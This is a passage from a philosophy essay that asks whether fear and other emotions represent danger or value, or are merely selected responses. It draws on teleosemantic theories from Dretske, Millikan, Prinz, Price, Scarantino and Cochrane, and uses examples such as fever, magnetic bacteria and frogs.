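It is less clear how far this generalises. Giacometti, Servino and colleagues (2026), in *When cold-bloods heat up*, combined 47 studies covering 49 species of amphibians and reptiles. On average, infected animals made themselves warmer. But for reptiles alone, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and there were signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. For warm-blooded animals, Lewis and Bonsall (2021), in *Modelling the Efficacy of Febrile Heating in Infected Endotherms*, call the benefit of extra heat unclear. Tilanus and Villamil (2025), in *Fever in Sepsis Revisited*, cite studies in which attempts to cool patients with sepsis were associated with higher mortality. But these studies were observational, and doctors may try harder to cool the patients who are already doing worst.

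Even for iguanas, the experiments show only that heat helps now. It seems fairly safe to infer that it also helped their ancestors, because bacterial infections are ancient, and drugs in the aspirin family suppress fever in fish, lizards and people, which suggests that all three inherited the same mechanism. So fever is very probably at least a selected response.

It is unclear whether fever is also an indicator. Compared with fish at either fixed temperature, the feverish goldfish had immune cells that made more nitric oxide, and fewer of those cells made the other chemicals they use against bacteria. The changing temperature could have caused this directly, or the cells could have evolved to use warmth as a sign of infection. The iguanas would survive better in the warm either way, so survival figures can't show which explanation is right. Evidence that frightened animals live longer would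 also not show whether fear is an indicator.

### The magnetic bacteria

Bacteria that steer by internal magnets are a borderline case. The magnets reliably point towards oxygen-poor water, and selection preserved them because they get the bacteria there. Unlike saliva, the alignment isn't useful in itself, since facing downwards helps only because the oxygen-poor water lies that way. On the first three questions, the magnets look like an excellent candidate for an indicator.

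It is hard to find a consumer of the bacterium's alignment. As Schroeter and colleagues describe the mechanism, the magnetic field turns the magnets, the magnets turn the whole bacterium, and the threads it swims with push it in whatever direction it is facing. A sailor reads a compass and then moves the rudder, but the bacterium is like a ship turned directly by a compass needle bolted to its hull. If a consumer has to respond to the state, there isn't one here, and the alignment is a selected response. One could reply that the swimming threads evolved to work with the magnets, and that they use the magnets when they push a body the magnets have turned. Which answer is right depends on what counts as "using", and more biology would probably not settle it.

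The philosophers Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla also deny that the magnets represent anything, for a different reason. They think that calling the magnets inaccurate when they lead the bacterium astray adds nothing, because biochemistry and biological functions already explain everything it does. Artiga answers that a complete explanation excludes another one only if the two are independent. On theories like Millikan's they are not, because a representation is just something that stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. Explaining a flood by the movements of H2O molecules does not show that there was no water. This is a good reply to Burge and Rescorla, but it does little to show that the magnets represent anything, since they would still need a consumer.

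A consumer is easier to find in Argentine ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90 percent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Sterelny doubts that the ants represent anything, because they depend on a single kind of cue. He contrasts them with the piping plover, a shorebird that distracts predators from its nest and can recognise an approaching threat in many ways. Artiga suggests that ants and plovers may differ only in what they represent. He adds that if human babies have an inborn representation of spiders, as some experiments suggest, it too depends on a few fixed features, such as curved legs and a long body.

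The four questions require one part of the ant to detect the chemical and another to act on the result, but they do not require a variety of cues. Ants seem to meet this requirement. So does a hiker who sees a snake and runs, since different systems recognise the snake and move the legs. It is harder to say whether the fear is a signal between these systems or already part of the running response.

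## Prinz's argument that emotions are set up to detect circumstances

In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz argues that the hiker's fear is a signal that works through the body. The sight of the snake makes the heart race, the brain senses the racing heart, and this sensing is the fear. He thinks the fear represents danger, not the snake or the heart.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A mental state represents something if that thing reliably causes it, and if evolution or learning set the state in place to detect that thing.
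2. Bodily changes, such as a racing heart, reliably cause emotions.
3. Core relational themes, such as danger and loss, reliably cause emotions too.
4. Emotions do not have the function of detecting bodily changes.
5. Emotions do have the function of detecting core relational themes.
6. So emotions represent core relational themes.

After arguing for the other premises, Prinz says he still needs premise 5. Without it, he would have shown only that emotions are natural signs of danger and loss, in the way that bruises are natural signs of blows.

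### Dretske's two conditions

The first premise comes from Dretske, who held that a representation must carry information and be capable of error. Prinz loosens the information requirement. On his version, danger reliably causes fear if fear would probably follow when danger occurred, no matter how often fear occurs without danger.

A state can be in error only if it has a function, and in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) Dretske described how a brain state could acquire one. The state happens to indicate something, gains control over some movement because it does, and from then on has the function of indicating that thing. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses a rat in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal can get food by pressing a lever. Suppose the lever delivers food only while a tone sounds. The rat already has an inner state that occurs when it hears the tone, but at first this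 state has no effect on its paws. As the food rewards well-timed presses, the state comes to control the pressing because it indicated the tone. If the state later occurs in silence, the rat has made a mistake.

Prinz sums up the account by saying that a representation is "set up to be set off by" something. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges, for example, but a thin crack can also make them fire. We almost certainly inherited these cells because they responded to edges in our ancestors, so a cell that fires at a crack misrepresents the crack as an edge. Learning can set up a representation too. A person forms a concept of dogs by meeting dogs, and if a wolf later activates the concept, the person has made an error. (A blow to the head might also make someone think of a dog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, but nobody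 would say that the thought was about the blow.)

These examples set different standards. In the simplest cases of learning, Prinz counts a concept as set up to detect dogs if encounters with dogs first produced it. The rat's state also had to take control of a movement because of what it indicated, which is close to requiring a consumer. If fear met this stricter condition, it would be a selected indicator and not just a selected response.

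### Registering the body

Prinz follows William James and the Danish physiologist Carl Lange in holding that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes. James thought that if we imagined a strong emotion and then took away every feeling of its bodily symptoms, no emotion would be left. Prinz adds that smiling can make people happier, that alcohol can relieve grief and fear, and that brain areas which monitor the body become active when people feel emotions.

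The evidence from spinal injuries is mixed. In 1966 George Hohmann found that patients reported weaker emotions after their injuries, especially if the injury was high on the spine and cut off more feeling. In 1988 Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher found that such patients had intense emotions and rated their fear higher than control groups did. Prinz replies that the brain's body-sensing areas can be active without signals from the body, much as people can picture an apple with their eyes shut. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because strong emotion in someone with little bodily feeling no longer counts against it.

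In Prinz's terms, emotions *register* bodily changes, which means only that bodily changes reliably cause them. It doesn't follow that emotions represent those changes. A state in the visual system may register a sharp change in brightness, but it represents an edge, because detecting edges is its function.

Prinz doubts that emotions have the function of detecting bodily changes, because knowing that one's blood vessels are constricting is not much use in itself. If fear had this function, it would also be hard to understand why people run when they are afraid, since a racing heart is no reason to flee.

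Prinz makes a similar point about decisions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients have no serious problems with memory, language or IQ, but they trust the wrong people and ruin their relationships. Damasio thinks they cannot anticipate how the results of their choices will make them feel. Prinz finds this broadly convincing, but he asks why failing to foresee a change in one's blood vessels should make anyone reckless. It would make more sense if the feelings stood for dangers and losses.

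Prinz's own theory allows a simpler explanation of why Damasio's patients choose badly. Pineda (2015) explains in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals* that Prinz thinks every emotion includes an inner command, which amounts to "more of this!" for pleasant emotions and "less of this!" for unpleasant ones. A person who could not foresee these commands would choose badly even if the feelings represented nothing about the world. Damasio's patients are therefore good evidence that feelings guide choices, but weaker evidence that feelings represent danger or loss.

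Prinz may also underrate the value of monitoring the body. The kidneys, for example, can keep the blood at the right concentration only because something measures it. Pineda, in *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?*, considers the possibility that sensing bodily changes was useful because it made emotional behaviour more flexible and easier to modify. This may be compatible with Prinz's view, which leaves room for emotions to represent bodily changes as well as something else. But he needs a positive argument that emotions detect danger and loss, since he can't simply dismiss the idea that they detect bodily changes.

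### The missing premise

A child's death, a divorce, a low grade, mislaid sunglasses and a bad weather forecast can all make people sad. Prinz thinks they all involve the loss of something the person valued. A sadist who smiles at a child's death may have lost nothing he valued, but he will be sad if he loses the freedom to prey on people.

This shows at most that loss reliably causes sadness, not that sadness is there to detect loss. Prinz rejects the argument that, because loss saddens people in every culture, sadness must have evolved to detect it. He thinks that many emotions are not universal, and that universality would not be enough to establish an emotion's function anyway. Bodily changes cause emotions in everybody, but he denies that emotions have the function of detecting those changes.

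Prinz gives two other reasons for this view. First, detecting danger explains what frightened people do. "Fear seems to be a danger warning system, not a heart monitor," he writes, because people flee from dangers and not from their own palpitations. Second, he uses a thought experiment. If emotions tracked bodily changes that happened in situations with no effect on anyone's well-being, it is not clear why genes or learning would have passed those emotions on. But if we had states that tracked danger and loss without any connection to the body, they would still have helped our ancestors and so would have been passed on.

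Prinz's thought experiment makes the right kind of comparison, similar to Sober's question about how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently. But it would work equally well for a blink. Eyelids that closed at random would have been of little use, while eyelids that closed when something flew at the face would have been useful, whatever mechanism closed them. We also blink because something is approaching, not because the lid moves. None of this makes the blink an indicator. The thought experiment supports the claim that fear helped only because it occurred with danger, but the same is true of selected responses. Prinz still has to show that some other part of the person uses fear as a guide.

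Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, similarly objects that emotional feelings could be useful without representing anything, because they could motivate people to cope with their situation. He borrows an example from Tyler Burge, who denies that salmon represent the location of the stream they return to. The fish compare the chemicals reaching different parts of their bodies and turn accordingly, which Burge thinks fully explains their route.

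Herzberg wants evidence that emotional feelings work more like vision. As a car approaches, its image on the retina grows, but we can still see the car as staying the same size, so vision distinguishes the car from the changing stimulation. He sees no evidence that bodily feelings pick out danger in a comparable way. Prinz could fairly reply that this standard is much higher than Dretske's. But Herzberg's objection about usefulness does not depend on it, since a selected response can be just as useful as an indicator.

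The thought experiment also assumes that selection or learning preserved the feeling because of some effect the feeling itself has. A feeling could be useful without this being true, just as the gaps in a baby's skull are useful at birth but did not evolve to make birth easier. Prinz calls his suggestions about why we acquired fear, anger and sadness "first approximations", which seems right, since they are plausible hypotheses about selection that still need evidence of the kind Kluger gathered for fever.

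### A beep and a dog's fur

Prinz argues that a feeling as simple as that of a racing heart can represent something as complicated as an immediate physical danger. He compares it to the beep of the radar detectors that some drivers keep in their cars. The beep represents police radar because police radar reliably sets it off and the manufacturer built the device to work that way, yet no part of the beep stands for police or for radar. In the same way, sadness could represent an irrevocable loss without containing one part for "irrevocable" and another for "loss". In *Emotion, Psychosemantics, and Embodied Appraisals* (2003), Prinz adds that a creature could have a state that represents danger without having a concept of danger.

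The comparison with a radar detector answers the worry about complexity, but it gives no reason to think that fear has the function of detecting danger, because the radar detector has its function only because somebody designed it.

Prinz also has to explain how someone could detect danger by sensing a heartbeat. He compares this with recognising dogs. An animal is a dog because of a biological property that nobody can see, such as its genes or ancestry, but people recognise dogs by their fur, barking and wagging tails. Prinz calls the biological property the "real content" of the concept and the features people recognise its "nominal content". On his theory, danger is the real content of fear, and the racing heart and other bodily changes are its nominal content. Sensing these changes is a way of detecting danger because they tend to occur when there is something to flee or fight.

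This works only if the bodily changes that go with danger are distinctive enough. In 1927 the physiologist Walter Cannon objected that fear, rage, cold, suffocation, fever and low blood sugar all affect the internal organs in similar ways. If they do, changes in those organs would be a poor way to detect danger.

Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer seemed to confirm Cannon's objection in 1962. They injected people with adrenaline and left them with someone who either clowned around or complained about an insulting questionnaire. Some then acted happy and others angry, though their bodily states were apparently the same. Prinz replies that both groups *said* they felt happy, and that their bodily states may have diverged once an emotion began. These points make the experiment much less damaging to his theory, but they don't show that fear has its own bodily pattern, which the theory still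 needs.

The comparison with dogs also fails for a more basic reason. A snake makes the hiker's heart race only if the hiker has already noticed it, whereas a dog's genes give it fur whether or not anyone notices the dog. Some process must therefore have distinguished the snake from harmless sticks before the heart sped up. That process is at least as good a candidate for a danger detector as the feeling that follows.

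### What the feeling was selected to do

Pineda thinks this order of events is a serious problem for Prinz. Selection preserves traits for their effects, not their causes, so fear could not have been selected for being caused by danger. This point alone is easy to answer. A smoke alarm is useful because it wakes people up, but waking them is useful only if smoke set off the alarm. Similarly, selection could have preserved fear for an effect that helped only when danger had caused the fear.

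But Prinz then has to say what the effect was. He cannot give the obvious answer, that fear gets the body ready to run, because on his theory the body's preparation, such as a racing heart, comes first and causes the fear. Pineda finds it very odd that an animal would prepare for a danger before it has any state that represents one. That seems less of a difficulty, since an eyelid also closes before anyone has had time to feel alarmed. Prinz's essay describes how the sight of a snake can reach the brain centres that control the body without any judgement that the snake is dangerous.

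The bigger difficulty is that the feeling must have a useful effect after the heart has sped up. It might keep the hiker moving once the snake is out of sight, or help the hiker remember the place and avoid it next time. The systems that control movement or memory would then be using the feeling as a guide, which would be a better argument that the feeling is an indicator than either of the two Prinz gives. But if the racing heart provided all the benefit, then the racing is a selected response and the feeling of it may be a by-product.

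Ideally, researchers would test what the feeling does by removing it while leaving the bodily changes in place, and then seeing what the person could no longer do. Studies of spinal injuries come closest, but the researchers mostly asked patients how strong their emotions were. Spinal injuries can also alter the bodily changes.

### Fears that people learn

Our ancestors had no guns or job interviews, so evolution cannot have prepared us to fear them in particular. Prinz suggests that a child who is afraid in a dark room may think "I'm in danger". After several such episodes, the thought can cause fear by itself, and the person can then apply it to exams. Each emotion builds up what he calls a calibration file, a collection of thoughts and perceptions that can trigger it. Jealousy might at first be triggered by the thought that a lover has been unfaithful, and later by the lover coming home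 late or smelling of someone else's cologne.

On Dretske's account, learning can set up an indicator, as it does in the rat, but not all learning does so. Suppose a man once panicked in a lift and has taken the stairs ever since. Each time he avoids a lift he feels relieved, and the relief keeps the habit going, although no lift has ever put him in danger. Learning has set up this fear, but not because the fear indicated danger.

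If we apply the simple test Prinz uses for the dog concept, the man's fear seems to represent lifts, because an encounter with a lift produced it. The fear would then be accurate whenever he stood in front of a lift, but it is more natural to say that he wrongly represents lifts as dangerous. Prinz can say this if learning only gave a new trigger to a state that already had the function of detecting danger. But then learned fears get their content from unlearned ones, so they can't help show that fear already had that function.

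Pineda thinks that a handful of unlearned fears is too small a basis to explain how a child arrives at a concept as sophisticated as danger. Snakes and darkness have little in common physically, and there are countless ways to group them that would leave out guns and exams. He also wonders what would happen to a child who rarely encountered any of the unlearned triggers.

### The frog and the fly

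The same difficulty arises for much simpler animals. When a fly passes a frog, it triggers a brain state that makes the frog's tongue shoot out. An airgun pellet can have the same effect. As Bergman explains, this brain state could plausibly represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object, but not a pellet. All three plausible candidates were present whenever the state helped the frog's ancestors to eat, so the frog's history, like that of the magnetic bacteria, does not seem to determine which one the state represents.

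Prinz calls this an embarrassment for theories like Dretske's, and he sketches three ways to narrow down the candidates. He rules out pellets because there were none when frogs evolved. Food and insects in general are too broad, because frogs also eat crawling insects, which may set off a different detector. To choose between flies and small, dark, flying objects, he follows Millikan in looking at how the frog uses the state. The frog tries to eat whatever set it off. Flies are good to eat and dark specks in general are not, so it makes more sense to say the state represents flies.

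Prinz doesn't claim this removes every ambiguity, and he accepts that some may be unavoidable in frogs. Artiga lists Prinz's fuller solution, from an earlier book, among many attempts to solve the problem, and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing.

Fear might represent danger, or it might represent the assortment of things that trigger it without learning, such as snakes, looming objects, sudden noises, angry faces and darkness. Suppose a harmless grass snake frightens a hiker. The hiker's fear is mistaken if fear represents danger, but accurate if it represents anything in the assortment, because a snake is present.

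Prinz's essay gives a good reason to think that fear is set up to detect danger rather than the particular things that trigger it. The items in this "hodgepodge" frighten us because they were hazards to our ancestors, and nothing else seems to unite them. His point about use also supports this view, since running away is a sensible response to a threat but not to darkness as such.

But Prinz said that the frog's state does not represent insects in general, because not all insects set it off. Not all dangers set off fear either. Carbon monoxide, for example, can kill people who notice nothing worse than a headache. By the standard he applied to the frog, fear should represent only the kinds of danger that we can recognise. He might reply that a representation can miss some of the things it represents, as the dog concept would miss a dog in a convincing disguise. But then it is unclear why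 the frog's state can't represent insects in general and miss the ones that crawl.

Fear could still be a selected indicator even if there is no fact about exactly what it indicates, but it would then be unclear whether the hiker frightened by the grass snake had made a mistake. Prinz later changed his mind about whether emotions represent such themes.

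## Theories that start from what an emotion makes the organism do

Snakes, darkness and sudden noises all cause fear, so Prinz could not show from its causes alone that fear represents danger. Millikan's theory starts with a state's consumers, the systems that act on it. On her account, a state represents whatever condition explains why acting on that state helped in the past.

### Millikan's consumers

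Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates the theory with the red-backed salamander. One mechanism in the salamander produces an inner state when it detects certain odours from predators, especially garter snakes. Another mechanism responds to that state by reducing foraging. To find out what the state represents, we ask why foraging less helped earlier salamanders. It helped when a predator was nearby, and otherwise they missed a meal or a mate. So the state represents a predator, even though only the odour reaches the detector.

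Millikan wants the least detailed explanation that works. A complete explanation of the salamanders' survival would have to mention that gravity stayed constant, but nobody thinks the state represents gravity.

Scarantino (2005), in *Explicating Emotions*, applies the model to fear roughly as follows:

1. The producer is the hiker's appraisal of the snake, which gives rise to fear.
2. The consumers are the systems that prepare the body, carry out actions and signal to other people.
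3. What these systems do in response to fear, such as running away, benefited our ancestors when they were in danger.
4. So fear represents danger.

Dretske's theory is compatible with fear representing either danger or the various things that trigger it. Millikan's theory supports danger, because only danger explains why running away helped.

The flexibility of fear supports the broad answer, "danger", on her method. Frightened people run, freeze, hide, fight and call for help, and the occasions when these responses helped may have had little in common except that something was threatening them. If fear only ever caused running, it would represent something like a threat that one can outrun. Famine might make "danger" seem too broad, since people can't escape it by hiding, and some philosophers complain that contents this abstract are no use to psychology.

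Millikan also requires less of the link between a sign and what it indicates. Scarantino imagines a stretch of forest in Borneo where a certain sound usually comes from a poisonous snake, but occasionally from an animal imitating one. On Dretske's strict definition, the sound does not indicate that a snake is there. For Millikan it can, because the sound and the snakes go together in that forest for a reason, and animals can benefit from heeding it. Fear's connection with danger is of this looser kind. (Scarantino accuses Prinz of taking over Dretske's strict definition, which seems unfair, since Prinz loosened it.)

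### Price on anger and irritability

In "Fearing Fluffy", the philosopher Carolyn Price used a version of Millikan's theory to work out the content of the appraisals that trigger emotions. *Affect Without Object* (Price 2006) extends this approach to moods. Her test requires that the mechanism producing the state have the function of bringing about some response whenever a certain condition holds. It also requires that the state carried the information that the condition held on the occasions that explain why the mechanism persisted.

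By this test, pain represents injury, and even the visual signal that triggers a blink represents something. But the blink signal only sets off a fixed movement, whereas pain also motivates people to find ways to protect the injury. Price therefore thinks that pain describes a situation and sets a goal, and she calls states that do both "appraisals".

Price's main example is Annie, who comes home from work in an irritable mood. When her colleague Bill phones about a problem at work, she snaps at him and slams down the phone. According to Price, Annie's angry appraisal represents the call as offensive and directs her to stop Bill from doing it again, by intimidating or attacking him. The appraisal describes an offence because the function of such appraisals is to motivate attacks only when an offence has occurred.

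Annie's irritability doesn't motivate her to do anything by itself, but it makes her quicker to notice slights and get angry. Price suggests that irritability is a state of vigilance that prepares people for a time when others are more likely than usual to treat them badly. The state behind Annie's mood may well be accurate if her difficult father is about to ring, but it may be false if she has just had too much coffee.

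Price admits that moods could instead be a collection of symptoms with no function, which would make them by-products. She takes the vigilance theory seriously mainly because it explains why moods change what people notice without motivating them to act. The theory also predicts that an apprehensive person will be poised to run but feel no urge to, whereas someone who wakes in a panic for no apparent reason will feel the urge. Price cites evidence that people in such panics do badly want to flee, though they may only be trying to escape the panic itself.

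If she is right, irritability is in one respect a better candidate for an indicator than anger, because it seems to help mainly by changing how other parts of the mind respond, as a signal does.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan calls states that describe and direct at the same time "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen that finds food makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call means both that food is there and that the chicks should go there and eat. Its descriptive content is the condition that made running over worthwhile, and its directive content is the behaviour it has the function of producing.

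The idea is attractive as an account of fear. Believing that a tiger is dangerous does not make someone act unless they also want to avoid danger, but a pushmi-pullyu state can produce behaviour without a separate desire.

Artiga argues that the idea applies too broadly. On Millikan's definitions, every representation has a consumer that needs some condition to hold in order to succeed, and every representation has the function of making its consumer do something. Every representation therefore both describes and directs. If so, Millikan can't explain how pure beliefs and pure desires developed out of simpler states, and the promise of explaining this was one of the theory's main attractions.

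One could reply that many beliefs don't have the function of producing any particular behaviour. The belief that it is raining might lead one person to take an umbrella and another to cancel a picnic. But Artiga thinks that, if so, Millikan cannot say what such a belief represents, because she fixes its content by what its consumers need to succeed. Price's version escapes at least part of this objection. She counts a state as directive only if it starts a process of choosing a response in order to reach some outcome, so the blink signal is descriptive but not directive.

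### Cochrane's feedback loops

The philosopher Tom Cochrane bases his theory of emotion on states that describe and direct at once. The simplest case he describes in *Precis of The Emotional Mind* is a creature with a heat detector. As the creature gets hotter, the detector becomes more active and makes it back away, without the need for a separate desire to be cool. Backing away cools the creature, which quiets the detector.

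Cochrane calls this a "valent representation" because it represents something positively or negatively, by triggering a response that increases or reduces that thing. By his definition, a living creature represents something in this way if a sign of the thing affects a detector inside the creature, the detector triggers a distinct response, and the response can reduce the thing's power to keep triggering it.

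Cochrane's slogan is that emotions are "valent representations of situated concerns". Pain responds to a harm that is already present, fear to an approaching harm, jealousy to a good thing that someone else is getting, and regret to a bad thing that need not have happened. For fear, Cochrane adds a second detector to the loop, which responds when signs of harm are increasing. A faint but strengthening smell can then make an animal leave an area before the harm is close enough to trigger the original response.

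This definition does not mention selection, which makes it closer to a causal-role account than to Millikan's. It also seems to include some unlikely cases. The cells that clear a bruise, for example, end their own work by removing the leaked blood. That appears to meet Cochrane's conditions, but it would be odd to say that clearing a bruise represents anything.

### Clams and prairie dogs

Hatzimoysis (2024), in *Valent Representation*, objects that pushmi-pullyu states are well attested only in very simple organisms. He gives three clear cases:

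- When herbivores attack a wild lima bean, its leaves release a chemical that makes other leaves secrete sugar. The sugar attracts ants, which defend the plant.
- Tellinid clams feed at shallow depths in the sand. They burrow deeper when they detect traces of crabs eating other clams, and come back up when the traces fade.
- Some bacteria detect damage from a neighbour's attack and strike back in the same direction. If they burst, they release a danger signal that puts the rest of the colony on the defensive.

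Hatzimoysis denies that the standard examples from more complex animals, such as bee dances and the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, are pushmi-pullyu states. Drawing on work by Mark Bauer, he argues that paper wasps, rattlesnakes, canyon wrens and prairie dogs can test whether a signal is true, and can keep the information in it while rejecting the instruction. He thinks they could not do this if the information and the instruction came as a single unit.

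This evidence seems to be mostly about signals between animals. A prairie dog may have reason to doubt a neighbour's call, but it doesn't follow that its own fear has separate descriptive and directive parts. In people, these parts seem hard to separate. Someone with a phobia of snakes may believe that a snake is harmless and avoid it anyway. Frightened people can stay where they are, but they usually have to resist an urge to leave, so the directive part of their fear is still present even when they don't act on it.

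Cochrane (2024), in *Replies to Hatzimoysis, Hufendiek and Sievers, Majeed, Gerrans, and Whiting*, defends as plausible the idea that creatures respond automatically to what they represent. His theory gives him reason to expect the clearest cases in simple organisms, because he holds that representation, action and evaluation start out merged and separate only as minds become more sophisticated. But he then has to explain why they would have stayed merged in human emotions. Hatzimoysis allows that valent representations may not depend on Millikan's idea, in which case his own objection would not affect them.

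### Scarantino's control systems

In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino describes two men called Matt who are visiting a circus when a tiger escapes. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, both want to avoid danger, and both run. One works in a bank and is terrified, while the other is a marine trained not to feel fear. Scarantino uses this case to argue that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain emotional action. A tendency to avoid the tiger has also taken control of the frightened Matt. This tendency interrupts whatever else he was doing, holds his attention and prepares his body. The psychologist Nico Frijda called this "control precedence".

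For Scarantino, an emotion is a system that controls action by giving one goal priority over others. Fear gives priority to safety, anger to removing an obstacle, and sadness to disengaging from things in general. These goals are abstract, so a person has to use ordinary reasoning to work out how to achieve them, and can also use it to override them. For example, an employee whose boss has insulted him may decide that his career matters more than retaliating.

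Scarantino thinks this improves on Prinz's view that fear contains the command "less of this!", where "this" is the fear itself. A person could obey that command by taking a pill to calm down, but fear of a tiger makes people try to get away from the tiger.

*Author Reply* (2026) defends a theory that explains most of what people call emotions by ordinary goal-directed processes rather than a special system. The theory leads to an eliminativist conclusion about emotions, which Scarantino and Prinz both resist. If the theory is right, there may be no separate fear system to which selection could have given a function.

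### Indicator or command?

Scarantino accepts that a tendency to avoid things is not, by itself, about danger, and he thinks Frijda's theory left this gap. He fills it by giving emotions a double function, so fear is not purely directive even though it puts safety first. On his account, selection preserved fear because it achieved safety when there was danger, and its function is therefore to achieve safety while correlating with danger.

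This isn't enough to make fear an indicator, because a blink has a similar double function, to shield the eye when something is about to hit it. Scarantino denies that blinks are emotions, but only because no emotion-like tendency shares their goal. Like Prinz, he still needs a consumer that uses fear as a guide to danger.

His theory offers an obvious candidate, the reasoning about how to get to safety. But fear might function in this reasoning simply as an order, just as a soldier who hears "Get down!" can obey without wondering what is coming. Millikan would still say that the order has descriptive content, since obeying it helps only when there is danger. On a stricter view, the soldier uses the order as a guide to danger only if he also does something like looking for the source of the threat.

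Fear sometimes seems to work in this second way. Price describes a woman, Dannie, who wakes in a panic, convinced that something terrible is about to happen but with no idea what. If Dannie then searches the house, she is using her fear as evidence. If fear only made people run, it would be more natural to call the appraisal the indicator and the fear a selected response to it.

### Fear of a harmless dog

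Suppose a friendly Labrador trots up to a woman in a park, and she is frightened and backs away. As with the grass snake, Dretske's theory doesn't settle whether her fear is false, since its function might be to indicate danger or only to indicate large animals approaching. On Millikan's theory her fear is false, because backing away from animals helped her ancestors only when the animals were a threat. The fear's directive content may still be satisfied, since she does get away from the dog.

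Price would say that the woman's appraisal of the Labrador was wrong, but her mood might not have been. If dogs had attacked several people in the park that week, she could have been right to be on edge.

Cochrane's theory gives a less definite answer. He says that fear represents an upcoming harm, which would make the woman's fear mistaken, since no harm was coming. But he also says that a state represents all and only the conditions that its response can regulate. Backing away puts distance between the woman and the dog whether or not it bites, so her fear might represent only that a dog is getting closer, which was true. Millikan can rule out this reading by pointing to the history of the response, but Cochrane's definition doesn't include that history.

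For Scarantino, the woman's fear prioritized safety when nothing threatened it. In his dissertation, he calls such fear inappropriate rather than false because he thinks its description and instruction are inseparable. Fear of a savage dog would also be inappropriate if it only made her tremble too much to escape.

He also describes fear without danger as a kind of malfunction, which seems too strong. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is not necessarily broken. Price, following Paul Griffiths, suggests that the mechanisms behind fear and anger may be easily triggered because they exist to detect things that are too important to miss. If so, the woman's fear could be false even though the system that produced it was working properly.

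## The view that emotions were selected but do not represent value

Price and Scarantino both infer what fear represents from what it did for our ancestors. Several philosophers accept that history but reject the inference. They can agree that fear saved lives because it tended to occur when there was danger, but deny that the woman's fear of the friendly Labrador is false. Her fear could simply be a selected response that happened when she didn't need it.

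### What a representation has to explain

Schroeter and colleagues think we should call a state a representation only if doing so helps to explain something. The internal magnets that some bacteria steer by fail this test, because the mechanics explain every turn the bacteria make. One sign of this is that scientists don't seriously argue about whether the magnets represent oxygen-free water, safety or the direction of the field, since the answer wouldn't change the explanation.

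Schroeter and colleagues use "representation" in a fairly demanding sense. They want to know whether emotions could justify beliefs about value and help people acquire concepts of it, as vision seems to do for colours. Fear could do this for danger only if it had a content of its own that did not come from the frightened person's beliefs. On a looser view, an animal represents danger if it behaves roughly as though it believed that something was dangerous. Few people would deny that frightened animals do this, but a robot that looked up every movement in a giant table could also represent danger in this sense, if its behaviour was convincing enough.

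Schroeter and colleagues set three requirements for an emotion to count as representing value. It must contain a vehicle, an internal structure that carries the content. Its accuracy conditions must be underived, meaning that they don't depend on anyone's interpretation. And it must represent a value, such as danger, rather than something like large teeth. Philosophers dispute all three points even for vision, but Schroeter and colleagues think that vision has a much better case than emotion.

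When a fire engine goes past, people perceive a single thing that is both red and noisy. It is hard to explain how the brain joins the right colour to the right sound unless it has an inner item for each. To represent danger, fear of a bear would likewise need an inner item that stands for danger, which the mind could combine with its representation of the bear. Many psychologists describe appraisals as representations, but some mean only that appraisals are inner states that help to produce flexible behaviour. On that definition, all flexible behaviour comes from representations, so calling an appraisal a representation does not specify what it contains. Fear might just be a complex way of processing the representation of the bear, with no separate item for danger.

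Schroeter and colleagues rely on Burge's contrast between vision and smell to explain underived accuracy conditions. An animal can find food by moving towards a stronger smell, and we can explain this without supposing that its nose represents anything beyond the chemicals reaching it. Vision starts from a flat pattern of light on the retina and constructs a model of solid objects at various distances. The model can be wrong about the objects even when the eye has registered the light correctly. Like Herzberg, Schroeter and colleagues find nothing comparable in emotion. A startle response, for example, is directed at the outside world but involves no model of what makes things startling.

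One could answer that a bear behind glass at a zoo looks much like a bear on a path but frightens far fewer people. Fear seems to follow the danger rather than the appearance, somewhat as vision follows the shape of a coin rather than the shape of its image. But visitors know that the glass will hold. If that knowledge keeps them calm, then they distinguish danger from its appearance through their beliefs rather than their fear.

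The demand for specifically evaluative content leads Schroeter and colleagues to object to Prinz and Price. They think theories like Millikan's confuse the explanation of a person's choice with the explanation of why the trait behind it evolved. Suppose a five-year-old chooses ice cream over broccoli. We can sensibly say that she found ice cream sweet in the past and likes sweet things. It would be odd to say that she perceived it as full of concentrated nutrients and likes those, although the nutrients may be why children evolved a taste for sugar. If she were after nutrients, we would expect her to reject artificial sweeteners. Similarly, by looking at how fear helped our ancestors, Prinz and Price arrive at an abstract content, danger, that may play no part in how fear works now.

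This complaint is more convincing for frogs, which will snap at pellets indefinitely, than for people. Most people stop being afraid of a snake when they learn it is rubber, just as a child who wanted nutrients would lose interest in sweetener. But people with phobias often stay afraid, and in everyone else a belief could again explain the change. Price could also reply that she is trying to explain why running away helped when it did, not just why frightened people run.

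If Schroeter and colleagues are right, emotions can still be evidence about value, but only in the way that natural signs are.

### Fitting a situation without representing it

Fear of a dog fits the situation when the dog is savage but not when it is harmless. Many philosophers take this to show that fear represents danger, since fear that fits would then be accurate. Schroeter and colleagues call this argument circular, because we could treat fit as accuracy only if we already knew that fear was a representation.

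Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, makes the same point with ordinary actions. It is appropriate to take an umbrella when it is raining, to eat salad with a salad fork and, for a Catholic, to genuflect before the altar. Someone who takes an umbrella displays prudence, but the action doesn't represent anything as prudent. Similarly, the woman's fear of the Labrador could be inappropriate without being false, which would be enough to explain why people criticise it.

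### Fear as an attitude

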